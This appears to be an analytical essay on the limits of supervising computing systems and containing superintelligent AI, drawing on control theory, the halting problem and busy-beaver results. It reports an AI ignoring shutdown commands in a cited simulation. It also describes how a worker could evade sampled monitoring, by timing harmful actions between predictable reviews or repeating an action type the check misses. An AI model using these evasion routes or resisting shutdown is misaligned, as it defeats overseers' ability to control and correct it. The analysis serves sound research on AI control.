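The monitor for the secret file enforces its rule in every possible run without advance information about whether the worker will read the file or what it will try to send. Like the supervisor with the list of addresses, it only has to check each message before delivery. Step 1 of the argument is therefore false for this kind of specification control.

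The result holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor before taking effect, and if the monitor can detect the harm from the action and what it has recorded about the past.

The first condition is hard to guarantee. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways of sending a message, some buried deep inside it, and that the designer has to identify them all. As with Lampson's channels, the secret can leak through a single one that the designer misses, even while the monitor blocks every message it sees. The worker must also be unable to alter the monitor's memory, since changing that one bit back would remove the restriction.

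When the monitor can see an action but can't stop it, it again needs some foresight. The factory supervisor blocks the first machine from starting because the machine might finish while the slot is full. The supervisor has to know what could happen next, which the designer can build in beforehand, but it doesn't have to predict what the machine will do.

If the second condition fails, the monitor observes the harmful action but has no basis for blocking it. Two chemical orders may be harmless separately and dangerous together, but a monitor can block the second if its rule lists the combination and it has a record of the first. It can't block a misleading message if nothing in the text distinguishes it from an honest one. The designer can forbid all messages on the subject, including honest ones, or try to build a supervisor that works out what each message would do, but no program can do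 that for every kind of harm. Emulating the worker wouldn't solve the problem either, because the supervisor already has the message and lacks knowledge of the facts and of its reader.

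## How much information a supervisor needs, from 2000

A supervisor that only blocks actions can wait until the worker attempts one. Keeping a quantity within limits is harder if the quantity drifts by itself, like the tilt of a rocket. The supervisor has to keep measuring and correcting it, and every measurement uses bandwidth. Since 2000, physicists and engineers have worked out how many bits such a supervisor needs.

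### Touchette and Lloyd's bound

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare two ways of controlling a system. An open-loop controller acts without measuring anything, while a closed-loop controller measures first and chooses its action accordingly. Both aim to lower the entropy of the system's state $X$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of state $x$. A switch that is equally likely to be on or off has 1 bit of entropy, and a switch whose position is certain has none. The information that the controller gathers is the mutual information

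$$I(X;C) = H(X) - H(X \mid C),$$

the number of bits that the controller's state $C$ reveals about $X$. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C).$$

Each bit that the controller gathers can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what it could have removed without measuring.

The paper's simplest example is a switch that is on or off with equal probability, and a supervisor that can either flip it or leave it alone. Flipping the switch without reading it achieves nothing, because it is still equally likely to be on or off. If the supervisor reads the switch and flips it only when it is on, the switch always ends up off, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy.

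A faulty sensor reduces the supervisor's effectiveness by exactly the amount of information the sensor loses. If the sensor is wrong 11 per cent of the time, each reading supplies half a bit. The switch then ends up in the on position 11 per cent of the time, which leaves half a bit of entropy.

The supervisor wouldn't need a sensor if it had a button that turned the switch off from either position. That action merges two states into one, as restoring a record from a backup does, so $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is 1 bit. The supervisor needs information only to the extent that its available actions keep different states distinct.

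Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), defined the open-loop term more precisely as the largest entropy reduction that one action can achieve from any starting distribution, not only the actual one. A dial with four equally likely positions shows why this is necessary. Lever A moves the dial from 2 to 1 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Lever B moves it from 3 or 4 to 1, from 1 to 3, and from 2 to 4. Pulling either lever without knowing the dial's position lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. But a supervisor that knows whether the dial is in the half containing 1 and 2 or the half containing 3 and 4 can choose the lever that always leads to 1, removing all 2 bits of entropy with only 1 bit of information. The open-loop term must therefore be 1 bit, which is what lever A removes when the dial is equally likely to be at 1 or 2.

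The proof treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop controllers, one for each possible reading. After the reading, the entropy averages $H(X) - I(X;C)$. Any action the controller then takes can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ more.

Suppose the supervisor in the reference pair must put the worker's whole memory into one chosen configuration, and that its actions only rearrange the worker's states without merging any. It can remove at most 64 million bits of entropy per second, because it can't read any faster. If the memory could start in any configuration, the task takes at least 12,500 seconds, even if the worker does nothing. With a circuit that sets the whole memory to zero, the supervisor could do it in one action without reading anything.

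*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the bound for a single action. Touchette and Lloyd derived a version for a controller that acts continuously. It counts only information the controller didn't already have, so rereading an unchanged word adds nothing. They also point out that control requires more than low entropy, since a control tower could achieve low entropy by turning away every flight.

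### Systems that create uncertainty

The switch stays where the supervisor leaves it. Touchette and Lloyd's other example is the logistic map, a rule that produces each number from the previous one:

$$x_{n+1} = r x_n (1 - x_n).$$

With $r = 3.7825$, the numbers jump irregularly between 0 and 1. The rule sends one value, about 0.7355, to itself, but after even a slight error, the numbers that follow move away from it. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke had devised a method for holding such a system near its target by changing $r$ slightly whenever $x$ comes close. In Touchette and Lloyd's simulation, the controller switched on at step 50 and held the numbers near 0.7355 until it switched off at step 150. The irregular jumps then resumed immediately.

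Near the target, each step multiplies a small error by about 1.78, which adds $\log_2 1.78 \approx 0.83$ bits of uncertainty. Every action available to the controller stretches errors this way, so the open-loop term is negative. The controller must therefore gather about 0.83 bits per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing.

### The data-rate theorem

Engineers reached a similar requirement for linear systems. An early source is Tatikonda's MIT thesis, *Control under communication constraints* (2000), which Sanjoy Mitter supervised. Tatikonda and Mitter later published general versions of the result. *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) deals with systems that have random disturbances.

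A linear system has modes, patterns of motion that grow or shrink by a characteristic factor from one measurement to the next. The factor is the magnitude of a number called an eigenvalue, written $\lambda$. If it is greater than 1, the mode is unstable, and an error in it grows until something corrects it. According to the data-rate theorem, a controller that receives $R$ bits per measurement can stabilise the system only if

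$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i| > 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|.$$

Stable modes add nothing to the sum, because errors in them die away without help.

With a single mode, the theorem follows from comparing how much the uncertainty grows with how much each message reduces it. Let the error $x$ change according to

$$x_{n+1} = a x_n - u_n,$$

where $u_n$ is the correction. Suppose the controller knows only that $x$ lies somewhere in an interval of width $w$. A message with $M$ possible values can divide the interval into $M$ parts, and at least one of them has a width of $w/M$ or more. The system then stretches that part by a factor of $a$. The correction can move the interval but can't make it narrower, so the new width is at least $aw/M$ in the worst case. For the width to shrink, $M$ must be greater than $a$, and a message with $M$ possible values carries $\log_2 M$ bits. Dividing the interval equally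 achieves this limit.

Gupta and Murray give the same argument for several modes in lecture notes, replacing the width of an interval with the volume of a region. They add that the data rate can vary, as long as its long-run average is high enough.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that a controller that receives a message at every step, while random disturbances keep arriving, needs the whole-number part of $a$, plus 1, different messages. If $a$ is 1.5, it needs two, so one bit per step is enough. If $a$ is exactly 2, it needs three. With only two, each message would halve the uncertainty and each step would double it, so the effects of the disturbances would accumulate.

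When the disturbances have a known maximum size $B$, the one-bit controller is very simple. It keeps a number $C$ that the error can't exceed in either direction. The sensor reports whether the error is positive or negative, and the controller pushes the other way by $aC/2$. The new limit on the error is

$$C' = \frac{a}{2} C + B.$$

For $a = 1.5$ and $B = 1$, a limit of 20 falls to 16 and then to 13, and eventually settles at 4.

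If disturbances have no maximum size, one will sooner or later push the error past the limit, and the controller would then keep making corrections that are far too small. Kostina and colleagues solve this by using an occasional message to report whether the error is still within the limit. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and tries much larger limits until the sensor reports that the error is within one of them. It then returns to its normal routine. Each message still carries only one bit, because both sides know from the schedule and the earlier messages what the bit means.

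This controller doesn't contain a copy of the system's future. It stores the factor $a$, the current limit and its place in the schedule.

### What the reference pair can stabilise

Suppose the worker runs a machine with an unstable mode whose error doubles every millisecond. The supervisor needs 1,000 bits per second for this mode, one for each doubling. Its link carries 64 million bits per second, enough in principle for about 64,000 such modes. The second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, a two-part study of noisy links, shows that each unstable mode needs a reliable stream of messages, so one mode can't use another's bits.

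The supervisor would reach the limit of its computing speed before the limit of its bandwidth. If it corrects each mode once per millisecond and each correction takes 10 steps, one mode uses 10,000 steps per second, and the supervisor can manage only 100 modes. It could manage 1,000 if it corrected each one every 10 milliseconds, but errors would grow 1,024-fold between corrections. The data-rate theorem doesn't limit how much the controller can calculate, so it gives only the minimum data rate needed.

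The calculation doesn't include the worker's memory or clock speed. A light pole one metre long, with a weight on top, needs constant correction to stay upright. A small error in its tilt grows about 23-fold per second, so balancing it takes at least 4.5 bits of information per second. The worker's temperature needs no correction if it settles by itself, even while the worker computes at full speed. A faster worker makes a quantity harder to control only if its speed makes errors in that quantity grow faster.

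The supervisor also needs information about how quickly errors grow. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that if the system's properties are known only within certain limits, the required data rate depends on those limits and on how unstable the system is. In that case, each prediction adds uncertainty that later messages have to remove.

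All these results assume that the sensor reports truthfully. If the worker writes the reports about its own machine, the supervisor could receive 64 million bits per second and still make the wrong corrections.

### Delay

A supervisor can have enough bandwidth and still respond too late. If it takes 20 milliseconds to act on a measurement, an error that doubles every millisecond grows in that time by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million. To keep a part of the machine within a millimetre of its proper position, the supervisor would have to detect errors of about a nanometre.

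Kostina and colleagues proved that a constant delay doesn't change the minimum number of messages. But a delay of $\ell$ steps multiplies the controller's error by $a^\ell$, and the disturbances that arrive during the delay add to it. Sending more bits can't undo this, because no message can describe a disturbance that hasn't happened yet.

The time available depends on how large the disturbances are compared with the error the goal permits. If a disturbance is a thousandth of the permitted error, the supervisor has about 10 milliseconds before the error becomes too large. It can take 10,000 steps in that time, which is ample for a simple correction. Making the disturbances a thousand times smaller would give it only 10 milliseconds more.

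An engineer can avoid the problem by putting a small, fast controller next to the machine and letting the supervisor set the controller's target. The controller needs little more than a multiplication and a few stored numbers for each mode. Like the hardware that checks memory addresses, it is as fast as the process it controls but has less memory than the worker.

### Unreliable links and nonlinear systems

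Missing messages have a similar effect to delay. Kostina and colleagues show that a controller can tolerate many missing messages if the gaps are spread evenly enough. With $a = 1.5$ and one-bit messages, it needs slightly more than 58 per cent of the messages to arrive.

Random losses are more dangerous because they sometimes come in long runs. Suppose an error doubles with each message that fails to arrive, and the link loses 10 per cent of its messages at random. Ten losses in a row multiply the error by about a thousand. The probability of such a run is one in ten billion, so at a thousand messages per second it happens about once every four months. Multiplying the error by about a million takes 20 losses in a row, which has a probability of one in $10^{20}$.

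In general, longer runs of losses are exponentially less likely, but the error grows exponentially during a run, so the probability of an error larger than $m$ falls only as a power of $m$. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that no controller can do better than this over a random link on which every message has some chance of failing. A supervisor with such a link can make large errors rare but can't rule them out.

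According to the same study, a controller that remembers only a fixed number of past messages has a finite number of possible corrections, so one of them is the largest, and a big enough disturbance will exceed it. This hardly matters for the reference supervisor, since a single 64-bit word can represent more than $10^{19}$ different corrections.

Most real machines aren't linear. In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues found that the lowest data rate needed to hold a nonlinear system close to a balance point is the same sum as before, calculated from the linear system that approximates it near that point. For the logistic map near 0.7355, this again gives about 0.83 bits per step. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that holding a nonlinear system near a point, keeping it inside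 a larger region, and stabilising it from any starting state are fundamentally different problems, although similar methods solve all three for linear systems. A supervisor that can hold a chemical reactor at its normal temperature may therefore need a different data rate and a different method to bring it back from far outside the normal range.

Other researchers have extended Touchette and Lloyd's approach. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Jean-Charles Delvenne and Henrik Sandberg adapted the bound to goals other than low entropy, such as minimizing an objective function. The paper treats control as reducing uncertainty about a chaotic system with many variables, and applies the theory to reducing drag in turbulent flow along a wall. The controller acts only at the wall to reduce drag, so it doesn't have to determine how every swirl in the fluid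 moves.

### Control that doesn't need a stream of measurements

These bounds apply to a controller that steers a system by measuring it. A supervisor with resource control may not need to measure the worker. It can withdraw the worker's disk space without knowing what is on the disk, and hardware can trap every address outside the worker's limits regardless of what the worker is computing.

A supervisor that controls by prediction may have all the information it needs and still be too slow to use it. If the worker is deterministic and receives no input, its program and current memory contents determine its output one second from now. A supervisor given both would in principle have no uncertainty about that output, but it might still need hours to compute it. Mutual information measures what someone could conclude with unlimited time, so it can't replace the earlier limits on how fast one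 machine can emulate another.

### When actions arrive faster than reviews

Holding actions for review takes time, and a queue forms if the worker submits them faster than the supervisor can review them. Suppose the worker submits 1,000 actions per second, and the supervisor needs 10,000 steps to review each one. The supervisor can review only 100 per second, so the backlog grows by 900 per second. An action submitted after one minute will wait nine minutes for review. If each action takes 1,000 bytes to describe, the backlog fills the supervisor's memory in just over a second.

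The supervisor can keep up only if

$$q \, s \, f \le v_s,$$

where $f$ is the number of actions per second, $q$ is the fraction it reviews, $s$ is the number of steps per review and $v_s$ is its speed. This resembles the condition for handling traps. With the supervisor's speed fixed, it can reduce $f$ by slowing the worker down, reduce $q$ by reviewing a random sample, or choose which actions to review according to their type.

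Slowing the worker to 100 actions per second lets the supervisor review everything. The worker can still compute at full speed between actions, so a job that is mostly calculation may lose little time, but a job of sending short replies would take ten times as long.

The limit has to be somewhat lower if actions arrive at random moments. When an average of 50 arrive per second, an action waits about 5 milliseconds for its review to begin. At 95 per second the average wait is 95 milliseconds, and at 99 it is about half a second.

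Sampling keeps the worker at full speed but lets most actions through unchecked. If the supervisor reviews each action with probability $q$ and always recognises a harmful one, the chance that it misses all of $k$ harmful actions is

$$(1-q)^k.$$

| Share of actions reviewed | Misses a single harmful action | Misses all of 10 | Misses all of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
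| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | practically never |

The reference supervisor can review 10 per cent of the worker's actions, so it would probably miss a single harmful one. If the worker repeats the action, the chance of missing every instance falls below 1 per cent by the 44th. On average, nine harmful actions take effect before the supervisor catches one. If each steals a penny, the loss is trivial and the supervisor can stop the worker. But if a single action could destroy the only copy of a database, reviewing 10 per cent of actions gives almost no protection.

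The figures are worse if reviews are unreliable. A reviewer that recognises only 80 per cent of harmful actions lowers the effective $q$ from 10 to 8 per cent, and it then takes 56 repetitions of a harmful action to bring the chance of missing every one below 1 per cent. The supervisor must also choose unpredictably which actions to review. If it reviews every tenth action, the worker can put its harmful actions in between.

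A supervisor can do much better if harmful actions have a recognisable form. Suppose only payments can do serious harm. Checking whether an action is a payment takes 100 steps, so checking all 1,000 actions per second uses a tenth of the supervisor's speed. The supervisor can still carry out 90 full reviews per second, which is enough to review every payment if payments make up no more than 9 per cent of the actions. As long as no payment goes through without review, a worker that submits too many to review at once would only delay its own payments.

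The quick check may miss some types of harmful action. Suppose it misses 5 per cent of them. If the type of the worker's first harmful action is random, that action has a 5 per cent chance of escaping review, compared with 90 per cent under random sampling. But if the worker finds a type that the check misses, it can repeat that action a million times and escape review every time. Under random sampling, each repetition would make detection more likely.

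The supervisor can therefore divide its reviews between the two methods. If it spends 80 reviews per second on flagged actions and 10 on a random sample of the other 920, it will need, on average, 92 occurrences to catch a repeated action that the quick check misses. If such an action occurred only once, it would still have a 99 per cent chance of getting through.

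## The argument applied to superintelligent AI, from 2016

The usual worry about superintelligent AI is a single catastrophic action, which sampling would probably miss. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, a 2016 preprint that became a journal article in 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and five other researchers argued that no program could reliably contain such a machine. Their argument relies on Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem.

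### The containment theorem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program called Halt could do this. A second program could then read any program's description and use Halt to check whether that program stops when given its own description. If Halt outputs yes, the second program runs forever, and if Halt outputs no, it stops. Given its own description, the second program does the opposite of what Halt predicts, so Halt can't exist. The contrary worker uses the same trick, but the halting problem has no deadline, so a faster Halt would fail too.

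In Alfonseca and colleagues' model, a superintelligent machine runs a program $R$ on an input $D$, the state of the world, and acts according to the output. Containing the machine takes two programs. Harm decides whether running $R$ on $D$ will harm people. Control blocks the run if Harm returns yes and allows it if Harm returns no.

The proof that Harm can't exist uses a program called HaltHarm, which can be built for any Turing machine $T$ and input $I$. HaltHarm runs $T$ on $I$ and then calls HarmHumans, a procedure that harms people within a finite time. Running $T$ can't hurt anyone, because a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if $T$ stops, so a working Harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

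For example, let $T$ search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742, is that no such number exists. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) notes that a Turing machine with only 25 states can carry out this search. To classify the matching HaltHarm program, Harm would have to settle the conjecture.

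This covers programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that $R$ can simulate a universal Turing machine, that $D$ includes every input such a machine could run, and that the language of $R$ contains an explicit HarmHumans operation. They conclude that no program can solve the containment problem.

Their paper also contains step 2 of the argument almost word for word. They infer that any solution must simulate $R$ in isolation, because finding out whether $R$ is harmful must not itself harm anyone. But a checker can also read a program without running it, and may find that it contains no instruction that sends anything out. Simulation also isn't enough, because a checker that only simulates $T$ never reaches an answer if $T$ never stops. The proof doesn't use the claim about simulation, so the theorem is sound without it.

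The 2021 article differs slightly from the 2016 preprint, which called containment incomputable. The article restricts this claim to "total" containment and adds a passage on approximate solutions.

### What the theorem leaves open

For a single program with a single input, the answer to "will it do harm?" is either yes or no. So either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct for that case, though people may not know which. The theorem rules out a method that works in every case.

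The assumption about universal machines is meant to extend the result to one particular AI, but being able to run any program isn't enough. Suppose a website lets students type in any Turing machine and watch it run. With unlimited memory, the site could carry out any computation, but if it only draws pictures of tapes, its owner can be sure it won't launch a missile. The proof applies to a particular AI only if that AI would run something like HaltHarm when it found one in its input.

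The proof doesn't depend on the supervisor's capacity. A supervisor with a billion times the worker's speed and memory would also fail, and even a superintelligence couldn't write a harm checker that works perfectly on every program schoolchildren might write. The theorem therefore doesn't support step 4 of the argument, which attributes the failure to the supervisor's lower capacity.

Control also has to allow every harmless run. A supervisor that may refuse harmless programs can block any program that arrives without a proof of harmlessness. The worker could write the proof, and the supervisor would only have to check it. Such a supervisor never allows a harmful run, provided the proofs use a correct definition of harm. The theorem implies that it will sometimes refuse a harmless program, but doesn't establish how often this happens or whether the refused programs would have been useful.

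A supervisor can also easily stop HaltHarm while it is running. Like the monitors that forbid particular actions, it can let $T$ run and block the call to HarmHumans if it ever comes, without determining whether $T$ will halt. Real harm is not labelled in this way. If it were, programmers could delete the operation. As with misleading messages, the supervisor may lack the knowledge of people and the world needed to recognise the harm, but that problem has little to do with the halting problem.

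Alfonseca and colleagues concede that the theorem has limits, since people might still contain an AI with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. They also point out that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

A checker's error rate depends on which programs it is given. A checker that misjudges one random program in a billion might misjudge every program a hostile AI selects, if the AI can find out where the checker fails.

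They also consider formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements. It works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but they think it would be useless for a superintelligence, which would be written in a general-purpose language and take the whole state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because engineers have verified compilers and operating system kernels written in general-purpose languages. Verifying one program doesn't require a method that works for every program in the language. The point about input is stronger, since nobody has a precise description of how the world would respond to everything an AI might do.

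### Rice's theorem and a reply

Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, a 1953 result, but describe it too broadly. They say it covers any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, meaning any property that some machines have and others lack. Having fewer than 100 states is such a property, and anyone can check it by counting the states. The theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, which any two programs with the same outputs must share.

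Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, bases a reply on this distinction. He accepts that containment is undecidable if it depends only on outputs, but thinks a contained machine must also avoid leaking secrets while it computes. A machine might write a secret on its tape, where an observer could read it, then erase it and produce the same outputs as a harmless machine. The two machines compute the same function, but only one is contained, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Fox concludes that the question is still open under his definition, although he suspects containment is undecidable.

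The reply doesn't affect the HaltHarm proof, which uses the halting problem directly. A similar proof may work for Fox's definition. A program could run $T$ in a notation that reveals nothing secret, then print a secret if $T$ stops. That program is contained if and only if $T$ runs forever.

The 2021 article also claims that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived, because Rice's theorem makes intelligence undecidable. Fox's point is more effective against this claim. Fox observes that people would hardly have called ChatGPT intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each query. If intelligence depends partly on speed, two machines with the same outputs can differ in intelligence, and Rice's theorem again doesn't apply.

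### Finite machines

The halting problem is unsolvable only for machines with unlimited memory. If a machine with $n$ bits of memory receives no input and hasn't stopped after $2^n$ steps, it must have repeated a state. Its state determines what it does next, so it will loop forever.

A supervisor can look for such a loop by saving a copy of the worker's state and comparing it with each later state. If it replaces the copy at intervals that double each time, it will eventually detect a loop of any length. The copy takes up as much room as the worker's memory, which is 100 GB in the reference pair. A short fingerprint of the state would take less room, with a small risk of error, but detection would take just as long. The worker could take up to $2^{800{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ steps before repeating a state, and at a billion steps per second the number of years would have about 240 billion digits.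 Even a worker with 100 bits of memory could run for 40 trillion years at that speed before repeating one.

No machine can always tell whether machines with much more memory will stop. The space hierarchy theorem, which Stearns, Hartmanis and Philip Lewis proved in 1965, shows that machines with more memory can solve some problems that machines with much less can't. A large machine can answer a yes-or-no question by stopping for yes and looping for no. If a much smaller machine could always tell whether the large one would stop, it could answer all the same questions, which the theorem rules out.

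For finite machines, the supervisor's capacity does matter, as step 4 requires, but this too is a worst-case result. For example, the worker that reports whether the number of ones is odd or even has 100 GB of memory, but it is easy to see from its program that it never stops by itself.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that establishing a property of a finite computer takes a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it, and so on. "Much larger" overstates the memory required, since looking for repeated states needs only about twice the memory of the computer being checked. The method is hopeless because of the time it takes.

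In practice, few supervisors need to know whether a worker will ever stop, because a timer that cuts the power after an hour guarantees that it will. It is harder to know what the worker might do during that hour.

### The busy beaver

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* illustrates how hard containment would be with an example from a game that the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962. Every Turing machine with $n$ states and two symbols starts on a blank tape, and the winner is the one that takes the most steps before stopping. $S(n)$ is the winner's number of steps. No program can compute $S(n)$ for every $n$. If one could, it would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, because any $n$-state machine still running after $S(n)$ steps will never stop.

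When the article appeared, mathematicians knew the values only up to four states. They had found a five-state machine that stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but they couldn't prove that the roughly 40 remaining machines would run forever. The authors reasoned that if such tiny machines were so hard to analyse, a superintelligence would be harder.

The five-state example is now out of date. In spring 2024 an online collaboration finished a proof that $S(5) = 47{,}176{,}870$, which Blanchard and colleagues wrote up in 2025. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines, and the proof-checking program Coq has verified it. Allen Brady, who had found the four-state value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this result.

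The collaborators couldn't have done it by emulation alone, because running a machine never shows that it will run forever. For most of the machines that don't stop, they found a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes none in which the machine stops, and can't be left once the machine is in it. For example, a machine that always moves right onto blank squares, and has a rule for each blank square it meets, can't reach a point where it stops. One of the five-state machines settles into a loop only after more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps. At a billion steps per second, an emulator would take more than $10^{35}$ years to get there. The proof that this machine never stops is therefore a counterexample to the claim that predicting a program requires simulating it.

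However, the result doesn't show that prediction is always possible, because the collaborators had no method that worked for every machine. They wrote programs that each handled a large family of machines, and 13 machines still needed individual proofs. The work took about two years and drew on earlier attempts going back decades.

At six states they ran into much harder problems. Blanchard and colleagues report about 1,214 undecided machines out of roughly 33 billion. One of these, called Antihydra, has a table of only 11 instructions. Its behaviour depends on a sequence that starts at 8. If a number $x$ is even, the next is $3x/2$, and if it is odd, the next is $(3x-1)/2$. The sequence begins

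$$8,\ 12,\ 18,\ 27,\ 40,\ 60,\ 90,\ 135,\ 202, \dots$$

Antihydra stops if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Nobody can prove that it will never stop, but if odd and even numbers turn up as randomly as coin tosses, the chance that it still will is less than one in $10^{224{,}000{,}000}$.

A supervisor would presumably accept those odds, so the example shows a gap between proof and practical confidence as well as a gap in what mathematicians know. But Blanchard and colleagues warn that such estimates can be wrong. A poor probability model predicts that some machines are certain to stop, although mathematicians have proved that they run forever.

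The known six-state champion runs for far too many steps to emulate. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound from June 2025 that starts with a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. The value of that tower is the height of a second tower of tens, and the second tower's value is the height of a third. The machine takes more steps than the third tower's value before it halts. Blanchard and colleagues predict, half in jest, that nobody will ever prove the value of $S(6)$.

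AI may help with some of these machines. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a system that studies runs of a machine, works out rules for skipping many steps at a time, and proves the rules correct. Some of the machines have still not been shown either to halt or to run forever. A supervisor could likewise compute the worker's state a trillion steps ahead without knowing whether the worker will ever do a particular thing.

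The comparison with superintelligence is also weaker than it seems, because a program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to predict. Antihydra fits on one line, and mathematicians found it by searching through billions of machines for the ones that are hardest to predict. A payroll program may have a million lines, but people wrote it so that others could tell what it would do. The number of states in a superintelligence therefore doesn't determine whether it would be as hard to predict as Antihydra.

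### Yampolskiy's and Haider's wider cases

Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a method that could control it could also control any easier case. Even if the worst case is impossible to control, easier cases may still be manageable, and he accepts that some kinds of control may work in some situations. But he considers partial control inadequate when human survival is at stake.

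One of Yampolskiy's main arguments concerns a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car might stop at once in the middle of the highway, pull over at the first safe place, or guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to a rest stop. It might also take the passenger to a gym without being told to. As the car relies more on its own judgement, foolish orders can do less harm, but the passenger has less control. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both control and safety. The trade-off is real, but it doesn't depend on which side has more capacity, because it also applies to a human chauffeur who is no cleverer than the passenger.

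Yampolskiy also predicts that if people and AI share control, people will become a bottleneck because their brains are slower, and will eventually lose their share of control. This is a forecast about what people will choose to do. A slow supervisor that controls the worker's clock is also a bottleneck, but the worker can't remove it merely by being faster.

Haider groups the case against complete control under five headings, which mix theorems with looser arguments. One argument, taken from Yampolskiy, compares the order "Disobey this order" with Gödel's unprovable statements. Obeying the order means disobeying it, and vice versa. But a light switch is perfectly controllable even though nobody can make it both on and off at once. The paradox rules out only obedience to contradictory orders, which control doesn't require.

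Haider's argument about verification rests on a theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955. It implies that a consistent system of axioms strong enough to describe its own proofs can't prove that everything it proves is true. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good, and it plans to build a successor that follows the same policy. It can't use its own axioms to show that all of the successor's proofs will be reliable, but it may still be able to prove narrower facts, such as that the successor can't write to a certain part of memory.

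Strength in Löb's theorem also depends on a system's axioms, not its speed or memory. The axioms of standard set theory fit on a page and are enough to prove that the usual axioms of arithmetic are sound. A supervisor with 1 MB could therefore use stronger axioms than a worker with 100 GB, although people would have to trust those axioms without a proof.

The evidence on shutdown is narrower still. Haider cites 2015 work by Nate Soares and colleagues on an AI designed to be indifferent to whether people switch it off. Such an AI wouldn't make even a small sacrifice to ensure that its successors could also be switched off. Haider also cites a 2018 simulation by Ryan Carey in which an AI ignored shutdown commands because its designers had set its rewards badly. Both show how particular designs can fail, but they don't prove that all designs must fail.

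Haider's remaining argument is that people disagree about ethics and can't reduce it to a list of rules. This may well prevent anyone from defining harm perfectly, but it would be just as true if the AI were very slow. Haider recommends giving up on complete control and focusing on monitoring, human oversight and early detection of unexpected behaviour.

### Systems built to be controllable

People who think control is possible often reply that nobody has to control an arbitrary AI, because engineers choose what to build. Yampolskiy quotes Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who consider it nearly impossible to control a much more intelligent system that is trying to escape, but point out that its designers choose its goals. He also quotes Paul Christiano, who sees no strong evidence that aligning AI with human intentions is impossible. Yampolskiy objects that such optimists, like most of the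 pessimists, offer opinions without proofs.

Melo and colleagues try to make the optimistic case precise. They accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but show that engineers can start from a few components with proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties. The result is an unlimited number of systems that need no further check. The method works well for a property such as always stopping, because two programs that always stop will also stop when run in sequence, but less well for harmlessness, because harmless components can do harm in combination.

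Melo and colleagues also propose a filter. A judge program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe one. The filter works with any AI that always produces an output in finite time. An ordinary neural network qualifies because it carries out a fixed number of operations for each input. The filter works like the supervisor with the list of addresses, but applies a more ambitious rule. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge program.

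Many AI systems run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in, and such a loop may never end. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, the preprint of the same paper, suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps, which makes its behaviour decidable in principle. They want the number of cases to be closer to $2^{80}$ than to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, but even $2^{80}$ steps would take the worker in the reference pair 38 million years. A forced stop can't undo what the system has already done. If the system has persuaded someone to continue its work, the harm can go on after the machine is off.

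The containment theorem allows for some systems to be controllable, so the question is whether a superintelligence would be one of them. Developers build today's large neural networks by adjusting billions of numbers until the network performs well, rather than by assembling parts with proven behaviour, and they often can't explain how the network works. It is easy to guarantee that each run of such a network will end, but hard to guarantee anything about its output.

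### Slowing the AI down

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* lists Bostrom's methods for limiting a superintelligence, including "stunting", which means giving the AI inferior hardware or data. If speed is the problem, running the AI on a slow computer looks like an obvious remedy.

Slowing the worker in the reference pair a thousandfold would give it the supervisor's speed of 1 million steps per second. The contrary worker would then need 10 seconds to run a forecast that the supervisor makes in one, so it could no longer learn the forecast in time to do the opposite. Any slowdown of more than a hundredfold would be enough. The supervisor would also have a thousand times as long to react to each worker step.

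The gap in memory would remain. In the time the supervisor needed to read the worker's memory once, the worker would take 12.5 billion steps, far fewer than before but still enough to overwrite that entire memory.

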